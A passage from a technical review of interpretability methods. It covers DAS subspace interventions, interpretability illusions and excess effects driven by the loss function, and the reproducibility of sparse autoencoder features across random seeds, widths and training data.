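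In *One mechanism for many mental spaces*, subspaces trained on one type of setting worked almost as well on the others, although the one trained on paintings transferred less well. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) adds a training loss that keeps swapped activations closer to those the network produces naturally. On synthetic tasks, this made swaps work better on inputs outside the training distribution.

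### A failed search for the carry in addition

Dalton (2026), in *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models*, used Boundless DAS on the final version of Olmo-3-7B-Instruct and a version from an early stage of its post-training. The models solved additions step by step in writing, and the variable was the carry into one column. For example, nothing carries into the tens column in 1342 + 2413 = 3755. Changing that carry to 1 should change only the tens digit, making the answer 3765.

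Dalton trained on 1,024 pairs in which the swap should change exactly one digit, and used 256 more to choose among layers, positions and seeds. The selected subspaces had 2,137 dimensions in the early version and 2,102 in the final one, about half of the 4,096 available. On 64 new pairs, swapping the subspaces produced the predicted answer for one pair (1.6%) in the early version and eight (12.5%) in the final one. In the early version, the swap also changed other digits more than a third of the time.

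These percentages count only completely correct answers, so chance is close to 0 rather than the 50% expected with two possible answers. They are still very low for subspaces of this size. The subspaces had not worked on the 256 selection pairs either, where the results were similar, at 3.1% and 9.4%.

The carry may not have been available at the chosen sites. Two-thirds of the way through the written solutions, linear probes identified it 57% of the time in the early version and 61% in the final one, while always guessing the more common value would have been right 57% of the time. Replacing the whole layer 27 activations of the eight tokens before the column's calculation did no better than DAS, and never produced the predicted answer on 64 pairs. The learned subspaces were at layer 7, so this is only an approximate comparison. Dalton notes that the carry could be spread over many tokens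 or represented nonlinearly, but that the results could equally be due to the wrong site, poor optimisation or a wrong hypothesis about how the models add.

### Transfer between languages

A much smaller subspace can work across very different prompts. In *Causal Interventions Reveal Typologically Organized Syntactic Mechanisms in Multilingual Language Models*, Boguraev, Nakai and colleagues (2026) trained a single direction on sentences in one language and swapped it in others. For instance, a direction learned from "The man near the cabinet is" and "The men near the cabinet are" should also switch the Italian verb from "è" to "sono". They tested up to 15 languages, four models and three constructions: verb number, pronoun gender, and questions such as "I know what she saw".

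Each search ran for 100 steps with four pairs per step, and each test used 100 new pairs. The score measured how far the swap moved the odds from the base's word toward the source's. Directions worked best in the language they were found in, but their effect in other languages was significantly larger than on two controls. One control used the same sentences with unrelated words as answers, such as "dog" and "run", and the other used a different construction.

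The sentences were close translations of each other, so a direction might have captured particular words rather than grammar. Boguraev and colleagues tested this with new answer words for two of the constructions, and the directions still generally transferred better than the controls. Transfer was weaker between languages with less similar grammar, for every construction and at every position tested. But languages with similar grammar also tend to share related words and tokens, and there were too few languages to separate these influences. There was some transfer between languages with different scripts, which suggests that shared tokens are not the whole explanation.

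For pooling, the gradual decline matters more than its cause. Moderate transfer is consistent with the languages' directions lying at moderate angles to each other, since the recovered effect is roughly the squared cosine of the angle. It is also consistent with the languages sharing one direction, with some languages' outputs responding to it more weakly. Training one direction on all the languages and comparing its loss with the losses from the separate searches could distinguish these cases.

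### What the subspace encodes

A trained subspace is named for the hypothesized variable used to label its training pairs, but other variables may produce the same labels. The subspace may therefore encode one of those instead, even when swapping it uses the network's normal mechanism. Training with cross-entropy also favors any swap that makes the predicted output more likely, even if the swap works through a pathway the network does not normally use or has a larger effect than swapping the whole activation.

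Hindupur and colleagues noticed such a difference in their comparison task. When they moved the representation of 99 from "the maximum of 99 and 61" into a prompt with 12 and 61, the model answered 12, not 99. The swap had changed which number the model treated as larger, and the model copied that number from the prompt. At the second number's position, a direction trained with DAS partly encoded the result of the comparison instead of the number, so they used a principal component there.

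One can test competing names by choosing inputs on which they predict different outputs. *A Mechanistic Understanding of Pronoun Fidelity in LLMs* (Trinley, Alabi and colleagues, 2026) does this with short texts in which a technician uses "they" and a customer uses "she". The model then has to continue with a pronoun for the technician. A model that binds pronouns to people should choose "they", one that repeats the latest pronoun should choose "she", and one that relies on stereotypes should choose "he". Boundless DAS found a subspace for each of the three mechanisms in six models.

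They then froze the subspaces and tested each on three data sets, each designed to isolate one mechanism. The recency subspace scored highest on the recency data in all six models, but the binding subspace did not score highest on the binding data in any of them. The binding and stereotype subspaces tended to succeed and fail on the same data, and Trinley and colleagues conclude that these two behave as one overlapping subspace.

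*Causal Sufficiency Without Semantic Alignment* (ICML 2026) reports a clearer mismatch. Three instruction-tuned language models judged whether arithmetic statements were correct, and DAS found an "arithmetic truth" subspace that could steer them from wrong judgments to right ones. On new statements, a probe of this subspace predicted each model's own judgment perfectly but did no better than chance at predicting whether the statement was correct, so the subspace encoded what the model was about to answer.

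If the models' judgments had usually been right, a perfect readout of them would also have predicted the truth better than chance. The models must therefore have been wrong about as often as they were right on these statements, which made the two variables distinguishable. When a model judges all the training statements correctly, its answer always matches the truth, so no loss computed from those pairs can distinguish the two variables, even if more such prompts are added. The training or test pairs must include sources that the model gets wrong, because a truth variable and an answer variable predict opposite outputs there.

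When the models wrote out their reasoning first, they judged more accurately and the computation bypassed the subspace. A subspace that controls the answer in every direct-answer prompt can therefore stop controlling it when the prompt asks for reasoning, even with the same task and network.

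## When a trained subspace has more effect than the whole activation

When the loss rewards likely answers, the search can find a subspace with a larger effect than the network itself produces. In a movie-review task, Tanyel and Ayvaz swapped activations at the word "cherished" in layer 10 of Qwen2.5-0.5B. Replacing the whole activation moved the answer by 9% of the total effect T, while replacing only the component along one DAS direction moved it by 86%. The first-order theory of M allows such a gap, but experiments are needed to determine how often it occurs in practice and how much of it the loss causes.

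### A dormant pathway in GPT-2

Makelov and colleagues studied an extreme case, in which patching the whole state has almost no effect but patching along a trained direction has a large one. They looked inside an MLP layer, the part of a transformer layer that processes each position separately. In GPT-2 small, an MLP layer computes 3,072 numbers and multiplies them by a matrix W to get the 768 it adds to the residual stream. The multiplication discards at least 2,304 dimensions, three-quarters of the space, which form the nullspace of W. Activations can differ along the nullspace without changing the MLP's output.

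The nullspace can therefore supply the disconnected part of the illusion described earlier. The other part is a dormant direction, which could affect the output but along which the activation has the same value for both inputs. Swapping along either part alone has no effect, but swapping along their combination does.

The combination can have exactly the same effect as a genuine direction. Makelov and colleagues' toy network turns a number x into three hidden units with values (x, 0, x) and outputs twice the second unit plus the third, which equals x. The first unit is disconnected, the second is dormant and the third carries the signal. With a base input of 1 and a source input of 5, swapping along (1, 1, 0)/√2 gives the hidden values (3, 2, 1). The output is then 2·2 + 1 = 5, the same as after swapping the third unit.

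They then tested GPT-2 small on indirect object identification. In a typical prompt, Mary and John go to a store, and the text breaks off after "John gave a bottle of milk to". The model should predict "Mary", the name that occurs only once. Earlier research had found that attention heads in layers 7 and 8 signal whether the repeated name came first or second, and that heads in layers 9 to 11 use this signal to copy the other name. The layer 8 MLP made no significant contribution.

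Makelov and colleagues trained one direction in this MLP and another in the residual stream after layer 8. They swapped the component along each direction between prompts that mention the two names in opposite orders, so transferring the position signal should make the model choose the repeated name. The table gives the average fall in the log odds of the correct name, as a percentage of their original value. A fall of 100% means the two names are equally likely.

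| Replaced part | Fall in log odds | Answers flipped |
|---|---|---|
| Whole MLP activation | −8% | 0.0% |
| Trained MLP direction | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same direction without its nullspace part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| Trained residual direction | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same direction without its nullspace part | 127.5% | 63.1% |

To first order, the part of the activation perpendicular to the trained MLP direction must counteract it by about 55 percentage points. This could mean that the layer contains two real signals that normally cancel. Makelov and colleagues consider that unlikely, because they expect to find such a direction in every MLP layer between two components that communicate a feature. The direction also lost most of its effect without its nullspace part.

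The residual direction kept most of its effect in the same test, and Tanyel and Ayvaz regard it as faithful to the model's computation. But they point out that it too had a larger effect than the whole activation at its site.

### Objections to the illusion

In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, several of the researchers who developed DAS reject the term "illusion". They argue that inputs naturally vary along directions that the next matrix discards, so even a faithful direction can have a component in that matrix's nullspace, and testing for such a component can lead to rejecting good explanations.

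The reply's example is the third unit of the toy network, which carries the signal. Removing its nullspace part leaves (0, 0.4, 0.2), and a swap with this shorter vector has only 20% of the original effect. This result depends on the vector's length. Makelov and colleagues' test swaps along the line that the vector spans, which means rescaling the vector to length 1. The reply states that rescaling would make the loss larger, but rescaling removes the loss, because the effect is then 100%.

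Even with rescaling, though, the test fails to identify the genuine direction in the toy network. The network's output responds to only one direction, (0, 2, 1), so the illusory direction, like the genuine one, reduces to it and keeps 100% of its effect. Without rescaling, the illusory direction keeps 40%, more than the genuine one. Makelov and colleagues call the distinction between the two directions artificial in this network, because rotating the hidden layer swaps their roles. In GPT-2, such a rotation would have to mix activations from different components.

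The reply also questions the size of the effect. GPT-2 solves the task about 92% of the time, but the MLP direction flipped only 4.2% of answers, which the reply interprets as a failure to find any relevant structure. Halving the log odds can barely change the probability of the correct name, for example from 0.505 to 0.5025. Makelov and colleagues had argued that a partial effect still matters, because several components often contribute to one signal and three such effects would change the answer.

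The reply's researchers repeated the search and obtained an IIA of 4% in the MLP and 70% in the residual stream, so there is little disagreement about where GPT-2 carries the position signal. But the low IIA in the MLP does not explain why one direction changed the log odds by 46.7% when the whole MLP activation changed them by −8%.

Another objection is to an experiment on factual recall, in which Makelov and colleagues trained each direction on one pair of facts and tested it on the same pair. Such a direction only has to produce one fixed answer. The reply recommends training on many examples and testing on others. This guards against memorisation, but Tanyel and Ayvaz found that the trained subspace still has more effect than patching the whole state.

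### Changing only the loss

Tanyel and Ayvaz classify methods by how their objective treats the effect of a swap.

- An effect-seeking objective keeps rewarding a larger effect. Cross-entropy does this until the answer is almost certain, and a plain logit difference does it without limit.
- A target-aimed objective is lowest at a chosen effect. An example is the squared difference between each pair's effect and T.
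- A representation-only objective ignores the effect. Differences of means, linear probes and PCA belong here.

Tanyel and Ayvaz tested how much the objective matters by training DAS directions with different losses from the same random starts. They used 90 tasks from six published sources, including grammatical agreement, sentiment and geographical facts, and fourteen models with 124 million to 32 billion parameters. One of the losses came from CDAS, a variant of DAS that Bao and colleagues proposed in 2026. They describe CDAS as making the same swap as DAS but training the model's whole next-token distribution to match the source run's. It minimises the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the two distributions, which is 0 when they are identical.

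At the readout, where G = T, the direction trained with cross-entropy had an effect significantly above T in 1,103 of 1,168 combinations of task and model. The median effect for each model was between 1.64 T and 3.00 T. Training for ten passes instead of one changed these results little, so unfinished training does not explain the excess. With squared error and T as the target, the median distance from T was 3.0%. With the CDAS loss, the medians were between 0.91 T and 1.06 T, but single results ranged from −0.15 T to 1.95 T.

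The formula for the largest effect of one direction explains why that effect can be much larger than T. On tasks with two possible answers, the median angle between the gradient and the average change in the activation was 79.7 degrees, for which the formula gives a maximum of about 3.3 T. The maximum calculated before training was typically within 2 to 6% of the largest effect that Tanyel and Ayvaz could find.

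They also checked whether a second difference between the inputs could explain the excess. Some agreement pairs change the noun as well as its number, for example from "minister" to "senators", and the change of noun might reduce the effect of whole-state patching. When they changed only the number, cross-entropy still exceeded T in all 84 combinations of task and model. On new prompts about geographical and similar facts, the excess remained in 223 of the 224 cases where a direction with an effect above T existed.

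Subspaces trained with cross-entropy mostly failed to exceed T in one kind of task, where the base answer was already very improbable. Lowering that answer's logit further hardly reduces the loss, although it would increase the log odds. In another task, name identification with twenty different names, no single direction exceeded T in any model, but subspaces of rank 16 and above always did. Different pairs of names have different gradients, so no single direction works for all of them. A pooled search at a low rank may therefore find no excess over T only because its rank is too small.

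### Excess effects inside the network

Tanyel and Ayvaz compared rank-1 DAS with G at 18,221 sites inside six small models. With cross-entropy, DAS had a significantly larger effect at 16,489 of them, by a median of 0.14 T.

G could be small because the site works only in combination with another word. The reference G* therefore takes the larger of G and the effect the site adds when it is patched together with one other part of the sentence. DAS still exceeded G* at 15,998 sites. At 4,300 of these, the trained direction had a significant positive effect but whole-state patching did not, even in its best context. Most of these effects were small, with a median of 0.04 T, but one in ten was above about 0.43 T.

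Much of the excess depends on attention. Tanyel and Ayvaz made the swap with all later attention weights fixed at their values from the base run. This removed 58% of the excess over G, summed across sites, while whole-state patching kept 90% of its effect. The trained directions had therefore often made later positions attend more to the swapped position than they would after whole-state patching. No attention follows the readout, so the excess there comes only from the geometry of the gradient and the activation change.

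Training a subspace to match T can produce too large an effect inside the network, because a site may transmit only a small part of T. With squared error and T as the target, effects exceeded G by a median of 0.09 T, nearly as much as the 0.11 T with cross-entropy. When Tanyel and Ayvaz used each pair's own G as the target with the same loss, effects stayed close to G. The CDAS loss has the same weakness as targeting T, since it matches the output of the full source run. It produced effects at 3,720 sites where whole-state patching had no significant positive effect, compared with 4,300 for cross-entropy.

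Even an untrained direction can have more effect than the whole activation. Summed across sites, patching along the difference of means had 0.88 times the effect of patching the whole activation, and the average gradient had 0.93 times. The direction halfway between them had 2.11 times the effect. Training with a loss that rewards larger effects steers the search toward such directions.

### A three-step check

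Tanyel and Ayvaz recommend three steps whenever someone reports the effect e of a trained direction.

1. Measure G* at the same site, with a confidence interval. At a complete cut it equals T.
2. Report e/G*. If the ratio is significantly above 1, attribute the excess to the direction that the objective selected, and do not count it as stronger evidence about the site.
3. If e is significantly above 0 but G* is not, do not take e as evidence that the network uses the site.

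Each swap is also repeated with attention held fixed. The whole check takes at most five forward passes per test pair. The table shows results for Qwen2.5-0.5B. The first four rows come from the movie review, and the last comes from a sentence about a doctor and a vaccination.

| Site | e | G* | e/G* | Share of e removed by fixing attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "sweet", layer 2 | 0.31 T | 0.50 T | 0.62 | 3% |
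| "sweet", layer 8 | 0.53 T | 0.54 T | 0.97 | 17% |
| "cherished", layer 10 | 0.86 T | 0.10 T | 8.5 | 89% |
| Readout | 2.98 T | 1 T | 2.98 | 0% |
| "very", layer 12 | 0.49 T | about 0 | – | 12% |

G* may include an effect that the site has only in combination with another word, so the first row is not evidence against DAS. The last row shows that an effect can be absent from whole-state patching even when it depends little on attention. A ratio near 1 shows only that the effect is the right size, and the direction could still differ from the one the network uses.

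### Keeping swaps near natural activations

A swap combines parts of two activations into one that the network may never produce on its own. For example, if natural activations fill a disc of radius 1, replacing the second coordinate of (1, 0) with that of (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which lies outside the disc. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* reports such divergence from natural activations for Boundless DAS, mean-difference vectors and sparse autoencoder reconstructions.

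A shift is harmless for many purposes if it lies in directions that the later layers ignore. In other directions, it can activate a normally inactive part of the network. The researchers constructed a small network in which adding the difference between two class means changes class B to class A. For one of the two class B activations, the change depends entirely on a hidden unit that is inactive for every natural example of either class. Adding a direction can therefore activate an unnatural pathway even if the method found that direction without using the output.

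They also added a context variable to the network. Normally, the network outputs a third class, C, only when this variable exceeds 1. After the intervention, it output C whenever the variable exceeded 0.75. So an intervention could give the expected answer in every context a researcher tests and still fail in an untested one, which is a particular concern when pooling only a few kinds of prompt.

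To keep swaps closer to natural activations, the researchers used a counterfactual latent loss. For each swap, they averaged natural activations from inputs whose variables already have the values that the swap should produce. In Alpaca's price task, if a swap should make the amount lie above the lower price while leaving it below the upper one, suitable inputs are prompts whose amount lies between the two prices. If h is the swapped activation and c is this average, the loss is

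½‖h − c‖² − ½ cos(h, c).

They added a small multiple of it to the usual DAS loss and repeated the Alpaca experiment with Boundless DAS. The swapped activations moved closer to the natural ones, and IIA stayed about the same.

On synthetic data with ten classes and two known features, the researchers applied the loss only within the feature subspaces and left out the DAS loss. The earth mover's distance, which measures how far one distribution must move to match another, fell from 0.032 to 0.007. IIA was above 0.99 with either loss. The new loss did better when they trained on one group of classes and tested on another. Across these runs, a smaller distance in training went with a higher IIA in testing. These settings are simple, however, and the researchers caution that a hidden pathway may still be active even when activations stay closer to natural ones.

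CDAS makes the output resemble a natural one and constrains the activation only indirectly, so a swap through a dormant pathway would satisfy its loss if the resulting next-token distribution matched the source run's.

### Nonlinear maps can fit almost any network

DAS could also find features that the network represents nonlinearly if it used a general invertible function instead of a rotation. But Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that, without restrictions, such a function can align almost any network with almost any algorithm for the task the network solves.

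The proof assumes that the possible inputs are countable, that every input gives a different activation at each layer, and that some activation at each layer can produce each output. It also assumes that the network solves the task and has enough neurons in the right order to match the algorithm's steps. Since an activation then identifies its input, a sufficiently flexible function can compute the answer the algorithm would give after the swap and choose an activation that produces it. The network only has to be able to output that answer, because the function has already computed it.

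The result extended in experiments to networks that could not solve the task. Sutter and colleagues used an invertible neural network as the map and tested Pythia language models with 31 to 410 million parameters on indirect object identification. IIA was close to 100% in randomly initialised models of every size. With an eight-layer map, it stayed close to 100% throughout the largest model's training, although that model began to learn the task only after about 3,000 steps. With linear maps, IIA followed the model's own accuracy much more closely but was sometimes higher.

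Nonlinear maps sometimes failed. In a small network that compares pairs of vectors, IIA stayed near 50% for an algorithm that copies the first vector, probably because the map was not flexible enough. On indirect object identification, IIA was low when the test prompts used different names from the training prompts.

A nonlinear map trained on several runs can also learn a different rule for each run, which would hide the disagreement between runs that pooling is meant to reveal. Its success on the training runs is therefore not evidence of a shared mechanism. A linear map is much less able to do this, but it can still select an in-between direction or a dormant pathway.

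### Training one subspace over many runs

When several runs contribute to one loss, an overly large effect in one run can compensate for a weak effect in another. Suppose direction p produces 2.0 times the effect of whole-state patching in run A but only 0.4 times in run B, while direction q produces 1.0 times the effect in run A and 0.9 times in run B. Direction q is the better shared direction, but some objectives select p instead. In the table, G is the same in both runs and the log odds on the base input are −4.

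| Average over both runs | p | q | Selected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recovered fraction | 1.20 | 0.95 | p |
| Cross-entropy if G = 10 | 0.35 | 0.005 | q |
| Cross-entropy if G = 2 | 1.97 | 2.22 | p |
| Squared error aimed at G, in units of G² | 0.68 | 0.005 | q |

If G is 10, both directions make the source answer almost certain in run A, so p's excess there lowers cross-entropy very little. If G is only 2, as it might be at a partial cut, even whole-state patching leaves the source answer improbable. Each increase then lowers cross-entropy by almost the same amount, so p's excess in run A outweighs its shortfall in run B, and cross-entropy favours p. Squared error against each pair's own G penalises both the excess and the shortfall, so it selects q in either case.

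Swapping along one direction can have the right effect in every run even if the runs place the feature differently. Suppose the inputs differ along (1, 0) in run A and along (0, 1) in run B, and the output is the sum of the two coordinates in both. Swapping along (0.707, 0.707) then recovers 100% of the effect in each run, but it does so by adding (0.5, 0.5) to the activation, a change that neither run's inputs produce. This can happen because prompts in one network share its later layers, which may respond to the same direction wherever the feature lies.

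This direction has zero squared error when G is the target, and because the output is correct, the CDAS loss would not reveal the problem either. The counterfactual latent loss would reveal it if the natural activations were averaged separately within each run. A rank-1 subspace cannot minimize this loss in both runs, but at rank 2 the whole plane reproduces each run's own change. Meta-PCA on the two differences of means would find the same plane without using the output.

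## Sparse dictionaries trained from different seeds

DAS looks for one feature the researcher has defined in advance. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) instead breaks every activation at a site into features, without labels and usually without using the network's output. Part of its dictionary changes with the random seed.

### How an SAE is trained

An SAE has an encoder, which computes a strength for each dictionary entry, and a decoder, which adds up the entries' directions multiplied by those strengths:

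z = σ(Eh + e), ĥ = Dz + c.

Here h is the activation and ĥ is its reconstruction. Column i of D is entry i's direction, which training keeps at length 1. The strength zᵢ is never negative, and the entry fires when zᵢ is above 0. The function σ sets most strengths to 0; in a TopK SAE, it keeps only the k largest. Older ReLU SAEs set only the negative values to 0 and add a penalty to the loss, based on the sum of the strengths. The main part of the loss is the squared reconstruction error, ‖h − ĥ‖².

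A dictionary usually has many more entries than the activation has dimensions, for example 16,384 entries for 768 dimensions, so the entries can't all be perpendicular, and different dictionaries can reconstruct the activations about equally well. Gradient descent ends in one of many local minima, and the random start influences which one.

### Matching entries between dictionaries

Two dictionaries may contain the same directions in a different order, so researchers first have to pair the entries. The simplest rule pairs each entry with the one in the other dictionary that has the highest cosine similarity to it, and counts a match if that similarity is at least 0.7. Several entries can then match the same partner. The Hungarian algorithm avoids this by finding the one-to-one pairing with the highest total similarity. The choice matters little in practice. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible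 Subspaces*, the two rules matched the same entries in 97.8% of cases.

A cosine of 0.7 is far above chance, since the closest of 16,384 random directions in 768 dimensions reaches only about 0.14. But the threshold is lenient for causal purposes, because two directions with that cosine are 46 degrees apart, and swapping along one would move the coordinate along the other only 49% of the way.

### How many entries recur

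Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained TopK SAEs on the outputs of MLP layers, using the same data in the same order and changing only the initial weights. They paired the entries of two dictionaries once by encoder weights and once by decoder directions, and counted an entry as shared if it had the same partner both times, with both cosines at least 0.7. By this strict definition, two dictionaries of 131,000 entries for Llama 3 8B shared 30% of their entries, and two of 32,768 entries for Pythia-160M shared 42%. When they trained nine dictionaries for Pythia-160M, about 35% of the entries in each had no counterpart in any of the other eight.

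Many of these unmatched entries had a clear meaning. One fired on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and a language model given this description could predict fairly well which texts made the entry fire. Paulo and Belrose conclude that a dictionary is a useful way to divide up the activations, but not a complete list of the features the network uses.

Comparing two dictionaries can't show whether an unmatched entry is rare across dictionaries or just happens to be missing from the other one. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* therefore trains 96 TopK SAEs on the residual stream at layer 7 of GPT-2, each with 16,384 entries and k = 64. It estimates each entry's reappearance probability p as the share of the other 95 dictionaries that contain a match. It calls an entry stable if p is at least 0.95 and unstable if p is at most 0.05. The average p is about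 0.75.

The type of SAE made a large difference. In the table, explained variance is the share of the activations' variance that the reconstruction captures. A JumpReLU SAE learns a separate firing threshold for each entry.

| SAE type | Entries firing per token | Explained variance | Unstable | Stable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with penalty | 62 | 83.3% | 0.3% | 81.0% |
| TopK | 32 | 86.2% | 5.3% | 61.9% |
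| TopK | 64 | 89.2% | 9.8% | 52.2% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 88.4% | 3.4% | 62.0% |

ReLU dictionaries were the most reproducible but reconstructed the activations less well. In TopK dictionaries, letting more entries fire improved the reconstruction but made the entries less stable.

Increasing the training data from 10 million to 10 billion tokens reduced the unstable share at first, but it then levelled off at about 8%. The share also varied by layer and model. In GPT-2 it was 21.9% at layer 4 and 3.1% at layer 10, and in the larger Gemma-2 2B it was at most 4.2% at the three layers tested with dictionaries of this size.

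As a control, the researchers trained SAEs on an untrained GPT-2 with random weights. The share of stable entries fell sharply, leaving most entries unstable, so the stability in the trained network is not just a by-product of the SAE's training procedure. Automatically generated descriptions of the entries could still score well on the random network, which makes a convincing description poor evidence that an entry will recur across seeds.

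### What the unstable entries do

Unstable entries fired on 0.18% of tokens on average, compared with 0.44% for stable ones. The unstable entries mostly responded to spelling. A typical description was "the substring 'Tor' at the start of words" for an unstable entry and "the word 'healthy' and related concepts about diet and well-being" for a stable one. The word "substring" appeared in 38.9% of descriptions of unstable entries and 11.3% of descriptions of stable ones. Given only the descriptions, GPT-5 classified entries as stable or unstable with 88% accuracy.

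To test the causal effect of stable and unstable entries, the researchers replaced GPT-2's activations at layer 7 with the SAE's reconstructions, left out some of the entries, and measured how much the next-token prediction loss rose. They left out either N stable entries or 4N unstable ones, because unstable entries fire less often. At the average firing rates, this removes about 1.6 times as many unstable activations as stable ones. Even so, the loss rose only modestly without the unstable entries and much more without the stable ones.

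This result suggests that dictionaries from different seeds agree best on the part of the activation that the network relies on most. But it is an average over ordinary text, so an entry for a rare word fragment could still matter a great deal where that fragment occurs.

### Subspaces that recur when entries do not

An entry may fail to recur because each dictionary divides the same subspace differently. Suppose a concept's values lie on a circle in a plane, and one dictionary covers it with entries at 0, 120 and 240 degrees. Every point on the circle is a sum of the two nearest entries with non-negative strengths. A second dictionary with entries at 60, 180 and 300 degrees covers the circle equally well. Each entry is then 60 degrees from its nearest counterpart, a cosine of 0.5, so none match. But both sets span the same plane, so the principal angles between their spans are 0.

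The researchers found signs of this in GPT-2. They first measured the effective rank of the unstable directions, which equals r if the directions spread evenly over r dimensions and is lower if a few dimensions dominate. In sets of equal size, the effective rank was 59 to 65% of the 768 dimensions for unstable entries and 80 to 81% for stable ones. At every rank, the main directions of one dictionary's unstable entries also captured nearly as much of the squared length of another dictionary's unstable entries as that second dictionary's own main directions did. A linear classifier trained to recognise unstable entries from their directions in one dictionary worked about as well on another.

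The unstable entries therefore occupy a region that recurs across seeds, but the region is large. An effective rank of 59 to 65% means roughly 450 to 500 dimensions, and a random subspace of that rank would already contain about 60% of the squared length of any direction. The overlap between seeds is still informative because it almost equals the overlap within one seed, which would not happen if the subspaces were unrelated. The researchers did not swap or remove the whole region, so its causal effect is unknown.

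### A synthetic model with a shared plane

To check that low rank alone can make entries unstable, the researchers built artificial 32-dimensional activations from 100 known features. Eighty were generic directions, and the other 20 lay in one plane. Each activation was the sum of eight randomly chosen features, so on average 1.6 came from the plane. The researchers then trained TopK SAEs on these activations from several seeds.

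The 80 generic features reappeared almost every time, and their entries pointed almost exactly along the true directions. The features in the plane reappeared with a probability of only about 0.25, and their entries matched the true directions poorly. Features in a plane are hard to separate because their sums are ambiguous. If (1, 0) and (0, 1) are active together, the activation contains (1, 1), which an SAE can also represent as 1.41 times the single direction (0.707, 0.707). This uses one entry instead of two, which helps when only k entries may fire.

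The subspaces spanned by the learned entries for these features overlapped between seeds clearly more than expected by chance, as in GPT-2. But rotation within the plane can't fully explain the low reappearance rate. A direction in a plane has a 25% chance of lying within 46 degrees of a random direction in the same plane. The chance of at least one such match rises to 77% with five random directions and over 99% with 20. A rate of 0.25 therefore suggests that the dictionaries had few entries in the plane, or that many of the entries also had sizeable components outside it.

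The SAE's reconstruction error still contained part of the missing features. The researchers picked activations for which exactly one unstable entry fired, and added that entry's contribution back to the error. If the SAE has the generic features right, the resulting vector is close to the true feature in the plane. Clustering these vectors recovered some of the 20 directions. The method requires knowing how many features to look for, and adding the recovered directions to the dictionary did not improve its reconstructions.

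The paper presents the model as showing that the mechanism is possible, not that every unstable entry in a language model arises this way.

### Are the matches real?

If many entries crowd into a small subspace, an entry could also match one with a different meaning simply because some direction is always nearby. Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026), in *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, tested how crowding relates to stability in Pythia-70m. They measured each entry's crowding as its average cosine with its ten nearest neighbours in the same dictionary. Crowded entries recurred more often, and a randomly chosen stable entry was more crowded than a randomly chosen unstable one about 82% of the time. They had expected isolated entries to recur most reliably, because crowded regions leave more freedom to rotate.

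Chance matches do not seem to explain this. Stable entries fired on the same tokens as their best match in the other dictionary, with a median correlation of 0.90. Their correlation with the second-best match was at most 0.03. The agreement was even higher in the most crowded regions. Lim and colleagues also rotated the other dictionary at random, which preserves its internal geometry but destroys any correspondence. After the rotation, crowding no longer predicted which entries had the closest matches.

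These results cover only entries that have a match, so the unmatched entries could still share a subspace. They show that a stable entry is usually the same feature in both dictionaries rather than an arbitrary direction from a shared region. As Lim and colleagues note, firing on the same tokens does not show that two entries have the same causal effect.

Their stability figures also depend heavily on k. About 64% of entries were stable at k = 64 and 56% at k = 128, but only 3% at k = 256. Most entries at k = 256 never fired, but even among those that did, only about 16% were stable. All seeds saw the training data in the same order, as in the GPT-2 and Pythia-160M experiments, and shuffling it differently for each seed might lower all of these figures.

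### Curved concepts

Another explanation is based on the shape of the concepts. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) studied concepts with many ordered values, such as years, temperatures, colours and days of the week, in layer 19 of Llama-3.1-8B. Each concept's activations lie along a curve or a curved surface. Moving an activation from the average for "Wednesday" toward the average for "Thursday" changed the model's output smoothly, so the curve matters to the computation.

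An SAE can represent a curve either with a few entries that span the subspace containing the whole curve and all fire for every value, or with many local entries that each fire for a small range of values. Bhalla and colleagues found a mixture of the two in the five types of SAE they trained. Adding entries kept improving the reconstruction of a concept well after the number of entries exceeded the number of dimensions the curve occupies. When the concept was calendar years, some entries fired on years with a particular last digit, and others encoded the decade.

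Different seeds can produce different entries for the same concept because there are many equally good ways to cover a curve. Bhalla and colleagues propose this explanation but did not measure it across seeds. Finding a shared subspace therefore first requires working out which entries belong together. Grouping entries by the cosines between their directions failed for days, colours and temperatures, because entries for distant parts of a curve can point in quite different directions. Grouping entries that fire together unusually often or unusually rarely worked much better. Projecting the activations onto the span of a group then recovered the shape of the concept more faithfully than the entries' individual strengths did.

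It also explains why pushing the activation along a single entry often works badly. Changing "Wednesday" to "Thursday" requires moving the activation along the curve, but the push moves it in a straight line off the curve.

### Dictionary width

If dictionaries only found convenient ways to divide up a space, one would expect their entries to change completely with the number of entries. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, argue that they should not. Their theory assumes that activations are sparse sums of a fixed set of atomic features. They prove that a sufficiently good dictionary with m entries then contains a close match to every atomic feature whose frequency is at least

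C · T(m),

where T(m) is the combined frequency of all features beyond the m most common and C does not depend on m. A larger dictionary should therefore keep the common features and add rarer ones. The proof requires a suitable sparsity and training data in which no two features always occur together.

They tested this on two embedding models, which summarise a text as a single vector. About 70% of the directions in dictionaries with 4,096 entries had a match in every larger dictionary, up to 131,072 entries. The theorem guarantees far fewer matches. For example, if a feature's frequency falls with the square of its rank, the guaranteed number grows only with √m. Dictionaries trained on different collections of text shared 26 to 59% of their directions, while at most 15% of the principal components of the same collections matched, and typically about 1%.

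This is consistent with Paulo and Belrose's finding that larger dictionaries share a smaller fraction of their entries, because the number of shared entries can rise while the fraction falls. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* reports that at layer 10 of GPT-2, 48.4% of entries were stable in a dictionary of 16,384 and 43.3% in one of 65,536, so the number of stable entries rose from about 7,900 to about 28,400. The entries added in the larger dictionary are mostly for rarer features, which recur less reliably.

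Peng and colleagues compared widths and data sets, not seeds at a fixed width, and they did not intervene on the models. Their results support the idea of a common core of directions but do not show whether the models use it.

### Penalising large weights

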